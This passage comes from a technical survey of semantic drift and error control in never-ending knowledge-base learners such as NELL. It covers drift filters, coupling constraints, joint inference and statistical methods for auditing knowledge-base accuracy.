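| 1–22 | 88,502 | 90% | ±6 points | 8,900 |
| 23–44 | 77,835 | 71% | ±9 points | 22,600 |
| 45–66 | 76,116 | 57% | ±10 points | 32,700 |

The margins come from the usual approximation 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), with n = 100. They are wide, but precision clearly fell, because the drop of 33 points between the first period and the last has a margin of about 11 points. The evidence that it kept falling after the middle period is weaker, since that drop of 14 points has a margin of 13.

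Weighting the three figures by the number of promotions gives an overall precision of 74%, with a margin of about 5 points. The later iterations were less precise than this average. NELL kept adding beliefs at nearly the same pace, but the number of true beliefs added fell from about 80,000 in the first period to 43,000 in the last, while the number of false ones more than tripled. By the end, roughly a quarter of the examples available for retraining were wrong.

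The damage was very uneven. Carlson and colleagues also picked seven categories and seven relations at random from those with at least ten beliefs, and judged up to 25 beliefs from each period. Precision stayed at 100% for recordLabel, the category of record companies, but fell from 40% to 20% and then to zero for cardGame. The web is full of casino spam, and NELL accepted strings such as "deposit casino bonuses free online list" as card games. With samples of 25, a category with a perfect score might have a true precision of only 86%, but the gap between cardGame and recordLabel is too large for sampling error to explain.

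The worst category, cardGame, also grew fastest. NELL promoted 552 card games in the middle period and 2,472 in the last, while its new cities fell from 3,362 to 1,002. Weighting the precision of all fourteen predicates by their number of promotions gives an average of 59% for the last period, close to the 57% for the whole knowledge base. Without cardGame, the average is 89%. Much of the decline in overall precision could therefore have come from a few predicates that produced many bad beliefs, rather than from NELL getting worse at everything.

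Drift does not explain all the poor results. Precision for the loosely defined relation productType was low from the start, at 28% in the first period, 44% in the second and 20% in the third. Precision for teamWonTrophy fell from 88% to 72% and then 44%, which fits the idea of drift better.

### Harder facts or inherited errors?

Carlson and colleagues offer two explanations for the decline in NELL's precision. One is that NELL found the easiest facts first, and the remaining facts needed better extractors to reach the same precision. The other is that its mistakes led it to learn more mistakes. They do not estimate how much each contributed.

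If the remaining facts are simply harder, a builder can have the system stop adding to a category or require more evidence, and the facts it already has will stay as accurate as they were. Inherited errors, however, damage the extractors too, so waiting makes the problem worse. Individual errors rarely show which explanation applies. For example, NELL accepted "Klingon Language" as an ethnic group. A pattern corrupted by earlier mistakes could have caused this, or it could just be a difficult case, since many languages share a name with the people who speak them.

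NELL seems to have been running short of new cities, yet 96% of those it added in the last period were correct, so a dwindling supply of facts does not by itself ruin precision. With card games, a dwindling supply and learning from earlier mistakes probably worked together. There are not many card games, and once NELL had found the common ones, most new candidates came from an almost unlimited supply of spam. Each piece of spam it accepted could then lead it to accept more.

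McIntosh and Curran's experiment gives better evidence because they applied the same filter inside and outside the loop. They used a bootstrapping program, WMEB, to collect ten categories of biomedical terms, such as antibodies, mutations and drugs, from 16 million abstracts of medical papers. Each category began with five seeds and gained five terms in each of 200 iterations. Average precision fell from 90.3% for the first 200 terms to 62.0% for terms 801–1,000.

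Their filter compares a new term t with the first n terms in its category and with the m most recent ones:

drift(t) = average similarity of t to the first n terms / average similarity of t to the last m terms.

Two terms are similar if they occur in similar contexts. McIntosh and Curran compared each candidate term with the terms the program accepted at the start and with those it accepted most recently. They rejected a candidate if it was less than a fifth as similar to the early terms as to the latest ones (a score below 0.2).

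Removing the suspicious terms after WMEB had finished did not improve precision. With n = 100 and m = 5, precision for terms 801 to 1,000 was 62.1%. The filter removed many incorrect terms, but others took their places on the list. Applying the same filter during the run, so that a rejected term could not introduce new patterns, raised precision to 79.3%. For antibodies it rose from 41.5% to 87.5%, and for mutations from 33% to 92%.

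This is strong evidence that errors lead to more errors. WMEB lost about 28 points of precision between the first 200 terms and the last, and filtering inside the loop recovered 17 of them. The other 11 may reflect harder terms, or drift that the filter missed. The proportions would differ for NELL. Even for WMEB, they probably overstate the filter's benefit, because McIntosh and Curran chose the threshold by trial and 79.3% was the best result of four settings. With ten random sets of correct seeds, the filter produced a smaller gain, raising average precision for terms 401 to 600 from 66.8% to 73.1%, although with the hand-picked seeds it had not improved precision at that stage.

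### Why the seeds stop mattering

Drift can occur without a misreading or an ambiguous word. In *Graph-based Analysis of Semantic Drift in Espresso-like Bootstrapping Algorithms*, Komachi, Kudo and colleagues (2008) proved that a simplified version of Espresso, an earlier bootstrapping program, ends with the same ranking whatever seeds it starts from. Espresso gives a pattern a high score if it occurs with high-scoring instances (candidate members of the category), and gives an instance a high score if it occurs with high-scoring patterns.

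Let M be a table with one row for each pattern and one column for each instance, where each entry measures how often the two occur together. The list of instance scores, i, starts with 1 for every seed and 0 for everything else. Each iteration computes the pattern scores p and then new instance scores:

p = M i, and then i = Mᵀ p,

where Mᵀ is M with its rows and columns exchanged. The program also rescales the scores, but this does not change their order. Apart from the rescaling, the scores after n iterations are

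iₙ = (MᵀM)ⁿ i₀.

Komachi and colleagues illustrate the danger with a program that is looking for tourist destinations and has Geneva and Bali as seeds. It eventually learns generic patterns such as "pictures" and "photos", which also occur with Britney Spears. Some invented counts make it possible to follow the scores. Suppose a specific pattern, such as "flights to X", occurs twice with Geneva, twice with Bali and never with Britney Spears, while the generic pattern "pictures of X" occurs once with each place and three times with the singer:

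M = [2 2 0; 1 1 3].

In the first iteration, the specific pattern scores 2 + 2 = 4 and the generic one 1 + 1 = 2. Each place then scores 2 × 4 + 1 × 2 = 10, and the singer scores 3 × 2 = 6. The ranking is right so far, but the singer's score now adds to the generic pattern's. In the second iteration, the patterns score 40 and 38, which gives each place 118 and the singer 114. In the third, the patterns score 472 and 578, each place scores 1,522, and the singer overtakes both seeds with 1,734.

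Every count in the table is accurate, and there are pictures of all three. The singer ranks first because the program takes sharing patterns with the seeds as a sign of membership, and applies this test repeatedly.

The singer still scores higher than each place after more iterations, and her score settles at about 1.26 times theirs. If the program starts with the singer as its only seed, her score is 3 times that of a place after one iteration, then 1.74, 1.42 and 1.32 times after the next three, and it approaches the same 1.26.

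The reason is a standard fact of linear algebra. An eigenvector of a matrix is a list of numbers that the matrix only stretches or shrinks, and the factor by which it does so is the eigenvalue. Any set of seeds can be written as a sum of the eigenvectors v₁, v₂ and so on of MᵀM, with weights c₁, c₂ and so on. After n iterations the scores are therefore

iₙ = c₁λ₁ⁿv₁ + c₂λ₂ⁿv₂ + … ,

where λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue. Its term outgrows all the others, and the ranking approaches that of v₁, the principal eigenvector. The seeds affect only the weights. In the example the two largest eigenvalues are about 13.8 and 5.2, so the influence of the starting point shrinks by a factor of 0.38 in each iteration.

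Jon Kleinberg's HITS algorithm, which ranks web pages by their links, uses the same mathematics and has the same weakness. Pages on the dominant topic rise to the top regardless of the query, a problem researchers in that field call topic drift.

The final ranking need not be bad under the theorem. If the generic pattern in the example had occurred only once with the singer, her score would have settled at about a fifth of each place's score. The result depends on which group of instances and patterns is most strongly connected in the text, and the builder cannot change that by choosing different seeds.

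The proof also depends on conditions that real systems seldom meet. It assumes that the program carries every instance and pattern over to the next iteration, however low its score, that it runs until the scores stop changing, and that chains of shared patterns connect all the instances. The full version of Espresso, for example, keeps only the best instances and patterns. NELL kept its seeds and all its other beliefs permanently, used several kinds of evidence and enforced constraints between categories, so the theorem doesn't describe it directly. The theorem does show that generic patterns can push a category away from its seeds if nothing in the design limits their influence.

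### Filtering, stopping early and staying near the seeds

Komachi and colleagues tested how much such safeguards help, using 394 occurrences of the word "bank", each labelled with one of ten senses. They gave the program one occurrence, without its label, as the only seed and had it score the others. The program then predicted the sense most common among the highest-scoring labelled examples. If drift dominates, the program will predict the most frequent sense, here the bank of a river, for every seed.

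The simplified program did exactly that from the ninth iteration on. A filtered version began with the 100 best occurrences and 20 best patterns, and let in 100 more occurrences and one more pattern in each iteration. It drifted more slowly, and it did best if Komachi and colleagues stopped it after the seventh iteration. They also tried two methods from the study of links between web pages. The percentages are the shares of occurrences that each method classified correctly:

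| Method | Most frequent sense | Other senses |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified Espresso | 100% | 0% |
| Filtered, run to convergence | 100% | 30.2% |
| Filtered, stopped at the best iteration | 94.4% | 67.4% |
| Von Neumann kernel | 92.1% | 65.1% |
| Regularized Laplacian | 92.1% | 62.8% |

Filtering alone left most of the drift in place. Across all the nouns in the same collection, it raised the share of correct answers only from 44.1% to 46.9%, while always choosing the most frequent sense would get 54.5%. Stopping at the best iteration raised the share to 66.5%. But Komachi and colleagues needed the right answers to find that iteration, and a never-ending learner by definition doesn't stop.

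The von Neumann kernel runs the same calculation but adds up the scores from all iterations, giving less weight to later ones. It multiplies the scores from each successive iteration by another factor of β, which the builder chooses. In the example with the singer, β = 0.01 gives each place a total of 11.4 and the singer 7.3. With β = 0.07, close to the largest value for which the sum is finite, the singer scores 263 and each place 218. The method therefore works only if β is small enough.

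The regularized Laplacian is more stable. It starts from the same links between instances, A = MᵀM, but subtracts them from a table D that contains only each instance's total link strength:

L = D − A, with final scores (I + βL)⁻¹ i₀,

where I is the identity matrix. An instance that shares a generic pattern with many others has a large total, and this offsets what it gains from those links. In the example, the singer's score is 6β/(1 + 6β) times that of each place, which is below 1 for any positive β. On the full set of nouns the regularized Laplacian got 67.1% right and the von Neumann kernel 67.2%, slightly better than filtering with the best stopping point.

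Both methods reduce drift by keeping the results close to the seeds. This suits a task with a fixed set of occurrences to classify, but a never-ending learner is supposed to find things that have little obvious connection with its first dozen examples. Komachi and colleagues also point out that programs for collecting names usually add what they find to the seeds, and that their own methods remained untested in that setting. NELL also added what it found to its seeds.

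### How to notice drift

The easiest check is to compare the oldest and newest members of a category. Mitchell and colleagues did this for emotions at iteration 100. The earliest entries included shame, guilt and regret, and the latest included "policy relevance", "practical assistance" and "fearand". The patterns had changed in the same way, from "tears of" and "pang of" to "other countries have expressed" and "browser with JavaScript". Something has clearly gone wrong, though it would be hard to say from these lists at which iteration.

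A large system needs to make the comparison automatically. McIntosh and Curran's drift score does this, but it gave inadequate results when new terms were compared with fewer than 20 early ones, so comparing them with the original seeds alone would not have been enough. The choice of seeds can also greatly affect precision. Across ten random sets of correct seeds, average precision for the first 100 terms ranged from 79.3% to 93.5% for WMEB and from 58.3% to 78.8% for another program, BASILISK. If a category drifts, it is worth rerunning it with different seeds before blaming the algorithm.

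Checking patterns can reveal mistakes earlier than checking beliefs. Carlson and colleagues note that "X are enabled in" probably occurs with only a few of the baked goods NELL knew. A pattern with such narrow support may be a mistake, but it may also lead to a part of the category that the system has not yet discovered, and a similarity score cannot always distinguish the two cases. The researchers suggest that the system ask a person, who can answer in seconds. Rejecting one bad pattern can prevent many false beliefs.

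Unusual growth in a category is another warning sign, and it is easy to monitor. Most categories have a limited number of common members, so the number of new ones should eventually fall, as it did for cities. A late surge like the one in cardGame is worth checking, as is a total that seems too large for the subject. By iteration 100, for example, NELL had 2,636 emotions and 490 patterns for finding them. A surge may have a harmless cause, such as a new source of text, but a quick look at the latest additions will usually show whether it does.

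If the system records which belief led to which, the builder can also check a belief by looking at the ones it led to. Li and colleagues found that a sound belief usually leads to names that the program finds often and by many routes, whereas a false one leads to rare names that don't belong in the category. An ambiguous belief such as chicken tends to lead to both. They also count how many mutually exclusive categories contain the same name, and measure how strongly chains of extraction connect that name to the beliefs from the first iteration. None of these signs is decisive, since some correct names are also rare, so Li and colleagues combine them in a trained classifier.

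More than 90% of the errors in the data were "drifting errors", in which the name belonged to an unrelated category. This doesn't show that earlier errors caused 90% of the later ones, because a misread sentence can produce a drifting error without any previous mistake.

Whatever signs a builder uses, they need to look at each category and relation separately. After NELL's first six months, its whole knowledge base had a precision of 71%. According to the project's own overview, reproduced on the website History of Information, NELL was reading about three quarters of its categories and relations with 90% to 99% precision, and many of the others with 25% to 60%. If each group's precision was in the middle of its range, the weaker quarter must have held nearly half of all the beliefs to bring the average down to 71%. Mitchell and colleagues found that 45 of the 182 predicates needed major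 correction, and the team said it did not yet understand why NELL became steadily better at reading some kinds of information and worse at others.

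## How to decide what the system may believe

A never-ending learner has to accept statements that nobody has checked, and a dozen seed examples give it little basis for judging them. *Coupled Semi-Supervised Learning* (Carlson, 2010), the doctoral thesis behind NELL's pattern reader, describes a bootstrapping program that started with 15 countries, including Austria, Egypt and Togo. The program looked for phrases typical of these names and chose "war with X", "ambassador to X", "war in X", "occupation of X" and "invasion of X". These phrases fit countries, but they also fit North Africa, the city of Freetown and planet Earth, so the program added all three to its list of countries.

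The seeds don't rule this out. The 15 names are countries, but they are also places that an army can invade, and the program had no example of such a place that is not a country. The learning problem is underconstrained, meaning that too many functions agree with the examples. Carlson had the program learn many categories at once, so that the members of one could serve as counterexamples for another without people having to provide more examples. When the program discarded patterns that often occurred with members of rival categories, it chose phrases such as "nations like X" and "countries other than X" instead.

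### Three kinds of coupling

Output constraints limit the answers that two functions may give for the same phrase. Two kinds are mutual exclusion (a city is not a scientist) and the subset rule (an athlete is a person). Carlson, Betteridge and colleagues (2009), in *Coupling Semi-Supervised Learning of Categories and Relations*, used both to create training data. Once their program accepted Boston as a city, it used Boston as a counterexample for scientists and treated the pattern "mayor of X" as evidence that X is not a scientist. It also used each new athlete as an example of a person.

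Type checks limit which categories a relation can connect. The relation between a company and its chief executive, for instance, accepts only a company and a person. Agreement constraints require functions that classify a phrase from different kinds of evidence, or views, to give the same answer. One view might be the sentences around the phrase, and another the lists it appears in.

Freetown shows how the three checks work together. It occurred with four of the five war-and-diplomacy patterns, enough for the formula in NELL's prototype to promote it as a country. Suppose the learner also has a category for cities and finds Freetown after "mayor of". Cities and countries exclude each other, so this is evidence against Freetown being a country. Suppose also that a sentence yields the candidate "Freetown is the capital of Sierra Leone". This passes the type check only if Freetown is at least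 a candidate city. In the 2009 program, accepting a relation also meant accepting its two arguments as members of their categories. If a program that reads lists then finds Freetown beside Accra and Dakar, rather than Ghana and Senegal, the second view also supports classifying it as a city. The learner rejects Freetown as a country and accepts it as a city.

The order in which the learner accepts beliefs still matters, as it did for Apple the company and apple the fruit. If it had accepted Freetown as a country first, the same rules would have counted against the correct answer.

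### The Coupled Pattern Learner

Carlson built mutual exclusion and type checks into CPL, NELL's pattern reader. In each round it does the following for every category and relation:

1. Extract. CPL uses the patterns it accepted in the previous round to find new names, and keeps the 1,000 that occur with the most patterns. It uses newly accepted names to find new patterns in the same way.
2. Filter. CPL rejects a name unless it occurs at least three times as often with the category's own patterns as with those of mutually exclusive categories. It filters patterns by the same ratio, using names.
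3. Rank. CPL orders the surviving names by how many accepted patterns they occur with, and the patterns by an estimate of their precision.
4. Promote. CPL accepts at most 100 names and 5 patterns. Each name must occur with at least two accepted patterns, and each pattern with at least two accepted names. For a relation, both arguments must also be candidates for the right categories.

If Freetown occurs 12 times with country patterns and 9 times with the patterns of rival categories, it fails the filter, because it would need 27 occurrences with country patterns.

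The estimate for a pattern p is

precision(p) = occurrences of p with accepted names / all occurrences of p.

If a pattern occurs 1,000 times, 300 of them with countries CPL has already recorded, it scores 0.3 even if the other 700 are with countries CPL has not yet recorded. The estimate is therefore pessimistic, and it favours patterns that occur mostly with recorded names. This bias is sensible because CPL usually errs by accepting patterns that are too general, but it also makes unfamiliar parts of a category harder to learn.

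The filter uses a ratio because many names have more than one meaning. "China" is a country and also a kind of crockery, so a rule that rejected any name ever seen with a rival category's pattern would reject "China" as a country. The right threshold is less clear. Carlson never tuned the value of three, and raised it to ten for NELL's prototype without a formal study. A name with 900 occurrences as a country and 200 as something else passes at three but fails at ten.

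### What coupling gained and what it cost

Carlson measured the effect of mutual exclusion and type checks by running CPL with and without them for ten rounds on 44 categories and 32 relations. Both versions read 514 million sentences from a crawl of 200 million web pages. Paid workers on the website Mechanical Turk then judged up to 30 facts for each category and relation, and three people voted on each fact. Carlson checked a sample of 100 verdicts and found 96 correct.

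The table gives the average precision across categories and relations, and the total number of facts accepted. The middle row shows the uncoupled learner's results after cutting its list for each category or relation to the length of the coupled learner's list, where the coupled learner's list was shorter.

| Learner | Category precision | Category facts | Relation precision | Relation facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
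| Coupled | 78% | 15,833 | 89% | 2,560 |
| Uncoupled, cut to matching length | 62% | 15,833 | 79% | about 2,500 |
| Uncoupled, all facts | 41% | 42,218 | 69% | 12,493 |

For categories, the gap between the coupled learner and the full uncoupled one is 37 points. It shrinks to 16 points when the lists have the same length, so more than half of the benefit came from accepting fewer items and the rest from choosing them better.

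Coupling did cost true facts. Weighted by the size of each category, precision was 79% with coupling and 42% without. The coupled learner therefore found about 12,500 true category facts and 3,300 false ones, while the uncoupled learner found about 17,700 true and 24,500 false. For five relations, including which city is a team's home and which sport it plays, the coupled learner accepted nothing, whereas the uncoupled one found between 18 and 680 facts for each, with a precision of 57% to 90%. (The uncoupled totals for relations need some caution, because three of them exceed the 1,000 facts that ten rounds should allow.)

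A never-ending learner trains on what it accepts, so 24,500 false examples would harm it more than 5,000 extra true ones would help. People might still prefer the uncoupled learner's output if they were going to check every fact on the list.

An earlier experiment shows that mutual exclusion and type checks have different effects. Carlson and colleagues ran their system on 30 categories and relations for 15 rounds and got an average precision of 84%. Precision fell to 64% when categories no longer shared their new members and patterns with one another, and to 62% without type checks. Removing the type checks lowered precision only from 83% to 79% for categories, but from 84% to 42% for relations. For the relation between athletes and their teams, precision fell from 100% to zero.

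Mutual exclusion and type checks also account for most of the gain from 41% to 90% reported for NELL in Mitchell and colleagues' 2010 slides. These checks raised the text-pattern learner's score to 78%, and requiring agreement with a second learner that used page structure raised it to 90%.

### How much is agreement worth?

Agreement between two sources is worth less if they tend to make the same mistakes. If both answer yes-or-no questions with an error rate e, and their errors have a correlation ρ, then

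share of questions on which both are wrong = e² + ρe(1 − e).

With an error rate of 20%, this comes to 4% if the errors are independent and 20% if they all have the same cause.

| Correlation of errors | Both wrong | Same answer | Shared answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 68% | 94% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 84% | 86% |
| 1 | 20% | 100% | 80% |

As sources' errors become more alike, the sources agree more often, but the answers they agree on become less reliable. If two components agree on nearly everything, the builder should therefore check whether both are accurate or just make similar errors.

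The table also overstates the value of agreement when most candidates are false. Suppose 100 of 1,000 candidates are true. Two independent sources will both accept 64 of the true ones and 36 of the false ones, so precision is only 64%. Combining agreement with constraints improves this. If a type check first removes 600 of the 900 false candidates, and the rest are no harder to judge, the sources will accept only 12 false ones and precision rises to 84%.

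Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that the errors of NELL's components were not completely independent. The components used different evidence but trained on the same beliefs, and as a result two of them wrongly classified persistent cookies as baked goods. To make the components' errors differ, a builder has to vary the training labels as well as the evidence, for example by training one component only on examples that people have checked.

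### Errors that break no rule

Constraints can reject a belief only if it conflicts with another of the system's beliefs. Mitchell and colleagues found that precision among NELL's 1,000 most confident answers was well above 95% for rivers and body parts, but well below 50% for machine learning authors. Many of the people wrongly classified as machine learning authors were computer scientists in other fields, such as Robert Kraut. NELL had no competing category for them, so accepting them violated no constraint.

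Mitchell and colleagues suggest adding categories such as authors in human–computer interaction. These would supply counterexamples, but the new mutual-exclusion rule would be wrong about people who publish in both fields. The approach also works only for competing categories that someone thought to add. An open environment always contains things that fit none of the ontology's categories, and mutual exclusion cannot keep them out of those categories.

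NELL's list of sports positions went wrong in a similar way. It had correct members such as "quarterback" and "first base", but NELL also assigned high confidence to phrases ending in "layer", including "defence layer" and "cloud layer". Some phrases with that ending are sports positions, but most are not, and NELL had no easy way to detect this.

Type checks also miss some errors, because they cannot tell apart two relations with the same types. Carlson's learner was meant to find each state's capital but drifted towards accepting any city in the state. Both relations pair a state with a city, so type checks could not catch the mistake, and precision was 60%, compared with 70% for the uncoupled learner. Carlson proposes adding the rule that a state has only one capital. The learner would then detect a conflict if it found both Austin and Houston as capitals of Texas, but it would still need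 other evidence to choose between them.

A type check is also only as reliable as the category it checks against. The coupled learner's precision for sports equipment was 20%, so checking against that category did little to keep errors out of the relation between sports and their equipment, where precision was 33%. For example, the learner accepted that soccer uses the equipment "player".

Mitchell and colleagues leave open under what conditions a learner that becomes more consistent also becomes more correct.

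### Hard rules, soft rules and joint inference

A hard constraint forbids any violation, while a soft constraint penalizes violations but allows them when the evidence is strong enough. Hard constraints suit definitions, such as that every athlete is a person, but they are dangerous when the constraint has exceptions or the system's existing beliefs may be wrong. Soft constraints avoid this problem, but a large amount of bad evidence, such as casino spam, can override them even when they are right.

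NELL eventually had over a million coupling constraints, including the if-then rules it had learned from its own beliefs. These rules must be soft constraints, because a rule learned from false beliefs may be false.

If the system considers one candidate at a time, soft constraints still leave the order of decisions to chance. In *Knowledge Graph Identification* (2013), Pujara, Miao and colleagues instead decided together on all the candidates for a knowledge graph, which is a knowledge base seen as a network. In one of their examples, NELL's extractors had found Kyrgyzstan under half a dozen spellings and labelled it both a country and a bird.

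Their method, probabilistic soft logic, gives every statement a truth value between 0 and 1 and measures how far each rule is from being satisfied. For "nothing is both a bird and a country", the distance is

φ = max(0, bird + country − 1).

If both values are 0.7, the rule is violated by 0.4. If they are 0.7 and 0.3, it is satisfied. The program looks for the truth values that minimize the total penalty, Σ wᵣφᵣ², where wᵣ is the weight of rule r. The extractors' confidences are also included as rules, which penalize any truth value below the confidence.

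An example with invented confidences shows what this adds. Suppose the extractors give "Kyrgyzstan is a bird" 0.7 and "Kyrgyzstan is a country" 0.6, and that the rules of the ontology must hold exactly. The best compromise lowers both by the same amount, to 0.55 for bird and 0.45 for country, so bird still scores higher. Now add a candidate with confidence 0.9, that the capital of the Kyrgyz Republic is Bishkek, and the information that the two names refer to the same place. Only countries have capitals in this ontology, so the value for the capital cannot exceed the value for the country. The total penalty is now smallest with country at 0.6, capital at 0.6 and bird at 0.4. Country now scores higher than bird because of the evidence about Bishkek, but the confidence in that evidence has fallen from 0.9 to 0.6 because of the doubt about whether Kyrgyzstan is a country.

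Pujara and colleagues tested the method on NELL's 165th iteration, using statements that people had already labelled. Recall is the share of the true statements that a method accepts. The last column, calculated from precision and recall, shows the number of false statements accepted for every 1,000 true statements in the test.

| Method | Precision | Recall | False statements accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
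| NELL's own promotion | 80.1% | 58.0% | 144 |
| Extractors' confidence alone | 78.1% | 88.1% | 247 |
| Joint inference, limited to statements near the test set | 77.7% | 94.4% | 271 |
| Joint inference, whole graph | 70.9% | 92.9% | 381 |

Joint inference found many more of the true statements than NELL did, but it was less precise, especially when it handled all the conflicting evidence in the graph. In the limited test, the ontology's rules raised recall from 83.9% to 94.4% but lowered precision from 81.3% to 77.7%, probably because most of these rules can create beliefs as well as block them. For example, if a false statement says that a town has a capital, the program will infer that the town is a country.

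The method did better on a music database to which Pujara and colleagues had added randomly generated errors, raising recall from 47.7% to 71.4% and precision from 94.6% to 97.0%. Because those errors were random, the surrounding facts were usually sound enough to expose them, whereas NELL's errors tended to come in groups that supported each other. Pujara and colleagues suggest that the result on the whole graph may also have been weak because they had learned the rules' weights in the limited setting, where the weight for mutual exclusion dropped significantly.

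A builder can trade some of the extra recall for precision by accepting only statements with the highest truth values. *Large-Scale Knowledge Graph Identification using PSL* (Pujara, Miao and colleagues, 2013) applied an earlier version of the method, with hard ontology rules, to NELL's 194th iteration. Precision was 96% for the top 1% of statements, 90% for the top 10% and 74% for the top 25%. Computing time is not much of an obstacle, since the later version produced a graph of 4.9 million facts in 130 minutes, while an average iteration of NELL took days. Mitchell and colleagues hoped to adopt this method for NELL, but in a system that retrains on its beliefs, the cut-off for accepting statements would matter at least as much as the inference that assigns their truth values.

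### Checking the output of language models

According to *TRIAGE* (2026), large language models have largely replaced pattern learners for extracting facts from varied text. The paper separates three questions about an extracted fact: whether the source text supports it, whether it fits the ontology, and whether it contradicts other facts. NELL's constraints address the last two.

Recent evidence suggests that these checks catch fewer mistakes when a language model makes them. In *What Does an Ontology Catch?*, Orzechowski, Tawfiq and Kosciolek (2026) had seven language models answer each of 210 questions about UniProt, a protein database, three times. The models wrote database queries, and a program used UniProt's published ontology to check the queries and the data they matched. The program flagged 18.9% of the wrong answers and 16.8% of the correct ones, so its flags were hardly more accurate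 than random ones.

Many of the wrong answers involved the right types of thing. In an example that Orzechowski and colleagues invented, someone asks who founded Dublin, and the model's query finds people who were born there. Every check passes because the answers are people and Dublin is a place. The researchers also planted errors in correct queries. Checks against the published ontology caught 55% of the errors that put in an item of a different type, 3% of those that swapped one value for another of the same type, and none of the 245 that changed the question's meaning, for instance by asking for the largest value instead of the smallest. The experiment tested answers to questions, not statements being added to a knowledge base, but NELL's type checks would also miss the error if an extractor recorded a city's natives as its founders.

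The false alarms came largely from the ontology. It did not declare some terms used in the data, and it defined one property as decimal when all 139 of its values were integers. An ontology that the researchers derived from the data flagged only 3.5% of correct answers, but it also flagged only 8.2% of wrong ones. Any set of constraints is worth testing on statements known to be true before it is used to reject new ones.

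A language model that saw the question, the query and the answer was a better judge. It caught all 41 changes of meaning it reviewed, and its flags on real answers were right about 16 percentage points more often than random flags. For the real answers, the judge was the same model that had written the query, so it probably made some of the same mistakes in both roles, and a different model might do better. But when the models revised their answers in response to the judge's reasons, they spoiled more answers than they fixed. A never-ending learner can avoid this by using a judge's verdict to hold a candidate back instead of having a model rewrite it.

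Other recent systems differ in what they do with a fact that breaks a rule. *Wikontic* (2025) keeps such facts and marks them for possible revision. *NS-ST-GraphRAG* (2026), a system for literary texts, sends each violation of a hard rule, such as a rule about family relationships, back to the language model with the rule and the passage. It adds up violations of soft rules into a penalty, and if a fact's penalty is too high, it keeps the fact in the graph with low confidence. Keeping low-confidence facts preserves unusual ones that may turn out to be true, and it is safe in a learning loop as long as they are not used as training examples.

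*Automatically Building and Updating a Knowledge Graph of MLIP Models* (2026) describes a stricter procedure for a graph of machine-learning models used in chemistry and materials science. A program lists every violated constraint, a language model corrects them, and the cycle repeats until no violations remain. One entry, for example, lacked the data set used to train a model. A name made up by the language model would satisfy a rule that only requires a data set to be present, so such a loop also needs to check each correction against the source text.

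## How to measure whether the stored knowledge is true

Checking for contradictions can remove some false beliefs from a knowledge base, but it doesn't reveal how many of the remaining beliefs are true. The most direct way to find out is an audit: draw a random sample of beliefs, have people compare each one with reliable sources, and work out how far the result might be from the truth. The formula behind the margins for NELL's prototype, 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), also gives the sample n needed for a chosen margin d if a share p of the beliefs is correct:

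n = 1.96² × p(1 − p)/d².

Someone who expects a precision of about 75% and wants a margin of 3 points needs a sample of 3.84 × 0.75 × 0.25/0.03², or about 800 beliefs. Halving the margin would take four times as many. The size of the knowledge base hardly matters as long as the sample is a small part of it, so 800 beliefs give about the same margin for a knowledge base of four million as for one of 100,000.

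Audits of this kind are common outside never-ending learning. *OmniCoT* (2026) describes a set of 20,560 machine-generated questions and answers about panoramic images. Four people checked each of 348 randomly drawn items and found 2.87% of the answers wrong, so the 95% confidence interval for the accuracy of the whole set is 95.4% to 98.9%.

The formula becomes unreliable when nearly everything in the sample is correct. If people check 50 beliefs and find 49 correct, the interval runs from 94% to an impossible 102%. If all 50 are correct, the margin is zero, as though every belief in the category were certain to be correct. Marchesin and Silvello (2025) point out that audits of knowledge graphs have relied on this formula, although real knowledge graphs are often close to 100% accurate. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative, gives 93% to 100% for 50 correct out of 50.

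*Credible Intervals for Knowledge Graph Accuracy Estimation* (2025), by the same two researchers, uses Bayesian intervals, which combine the sample with a prior assumption about the accuracy. If every accuracy from 0% to 100% is considered equally likely beforehand, and all 50 facts in a sample turn out to be correct, there is a 95% probability that the true accuracy is above 94%. With a small sample, the result depends noticeably on the prior, so an audit should state which prior it used.

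### Making audits cheaper

An audit mainly requires people's time. *Efficient Knowledge Graph Accuracy Evaluation* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2019) proposed a sampling method with statistical guarantees and noted that earlier research had largely ignored the problem.

Auditors can save time by checking several beliefs about the same thing together. Someone who has looked up a city to check its country can quickly check its mayor too. *Efficient and Reliable Estimation of Named Entity Linking Quality* (2026) describes a two-stage version of this, in which the auditor samples clusters of related statements and then checks at most m from each.

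Beliefs about the same thing tend to be right or wrong together, so each one adds less information. If their correctness has a correlation of ρ, an audit that checks m beliefs about each thing needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many beliefs to be equally precise. With m = 5 and ρ = 0.2, the 800 beliefs become 1,440, but they concern only 288 things. If looking up a thing takes a minute and judging each belief takes another 20 seconds, the audit takes about 13 hours, compared with 18 for 800 beliefs about different things.

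A language model can also help, even if its judgements are unreliable. In *LLMs as Stratification Signal*, Marchesin, Ceccarello and Silvello use language models' predictions to divide a knowledge graph into groups, then have people check a random sample from each. If the models split the beliefs into halves that are 95% and 55% correct, about 630 checks give the same margin of error as 800 without the division. If the models divide the beliefs badly, the auditor loses the saving, but the estimate remains sound because only people judge whether the sampled beliefs are true. On real knowledge graphs, the method reduced costs by 11% to 54% compared with sampling without groups or with groups based on the graph's structure.

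Prediction-powered inference, one of the methods that *When Does Better Confidence Improve a Knowledge-Graph Audit?* (2026) reviews, makes more direct use of a model's judgements. The model judges every belief, people judge a random sample, and the auditor uses the sample to correct the model's bias:

estimate = model's acceptance rate on all beliefs + (people's rate − model's rate on the sample).

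Suppose the model accepts 80% of all beliefs, and people check a sample of 400. If the model accepts 80% of that sample and people accept 74%, the corrected estimate is 74%. People's judgements alone would give the same estimate, with a margin of error of 4.3 points. If the model and the people disagree on only 10% of the sample, the correction reduces the margin to about 3 points.

All these methods need to choose beliefs at least partly at random. If reviewers check only the beliefs with the lowest confidence, they will find more errors per hour, but the error rate among those beliefs will be higher than in the knowledge base as a whole. It's therefore sensible to reserve some of the reviewers' time for a random sample, even when most of it goes to finding and fixing mistakes.

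### Did NELL become a better reader?

An audit measures the beliefs a system holds at one time. To find out whether NELL's reading had improved over the years, Mitchell and colleagues took its knowledge base from 12 iterations, ranging from the 166th to the 1,026th (November 2016). They retrained NELL's components on each knowledge base and let each resulting version read the web. For each of 18 categories and 13 relations, they ranked each version's 1,000 most confident new predictions.

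People then judged the top 10 predictions on each list, 20 drawn at random from ranks 11 to 100, and 20 more from ranks 101 to 1,000. Because different versions often made the same prediction, this came to about 350 different statements per category or relation and about 11,000 in all.

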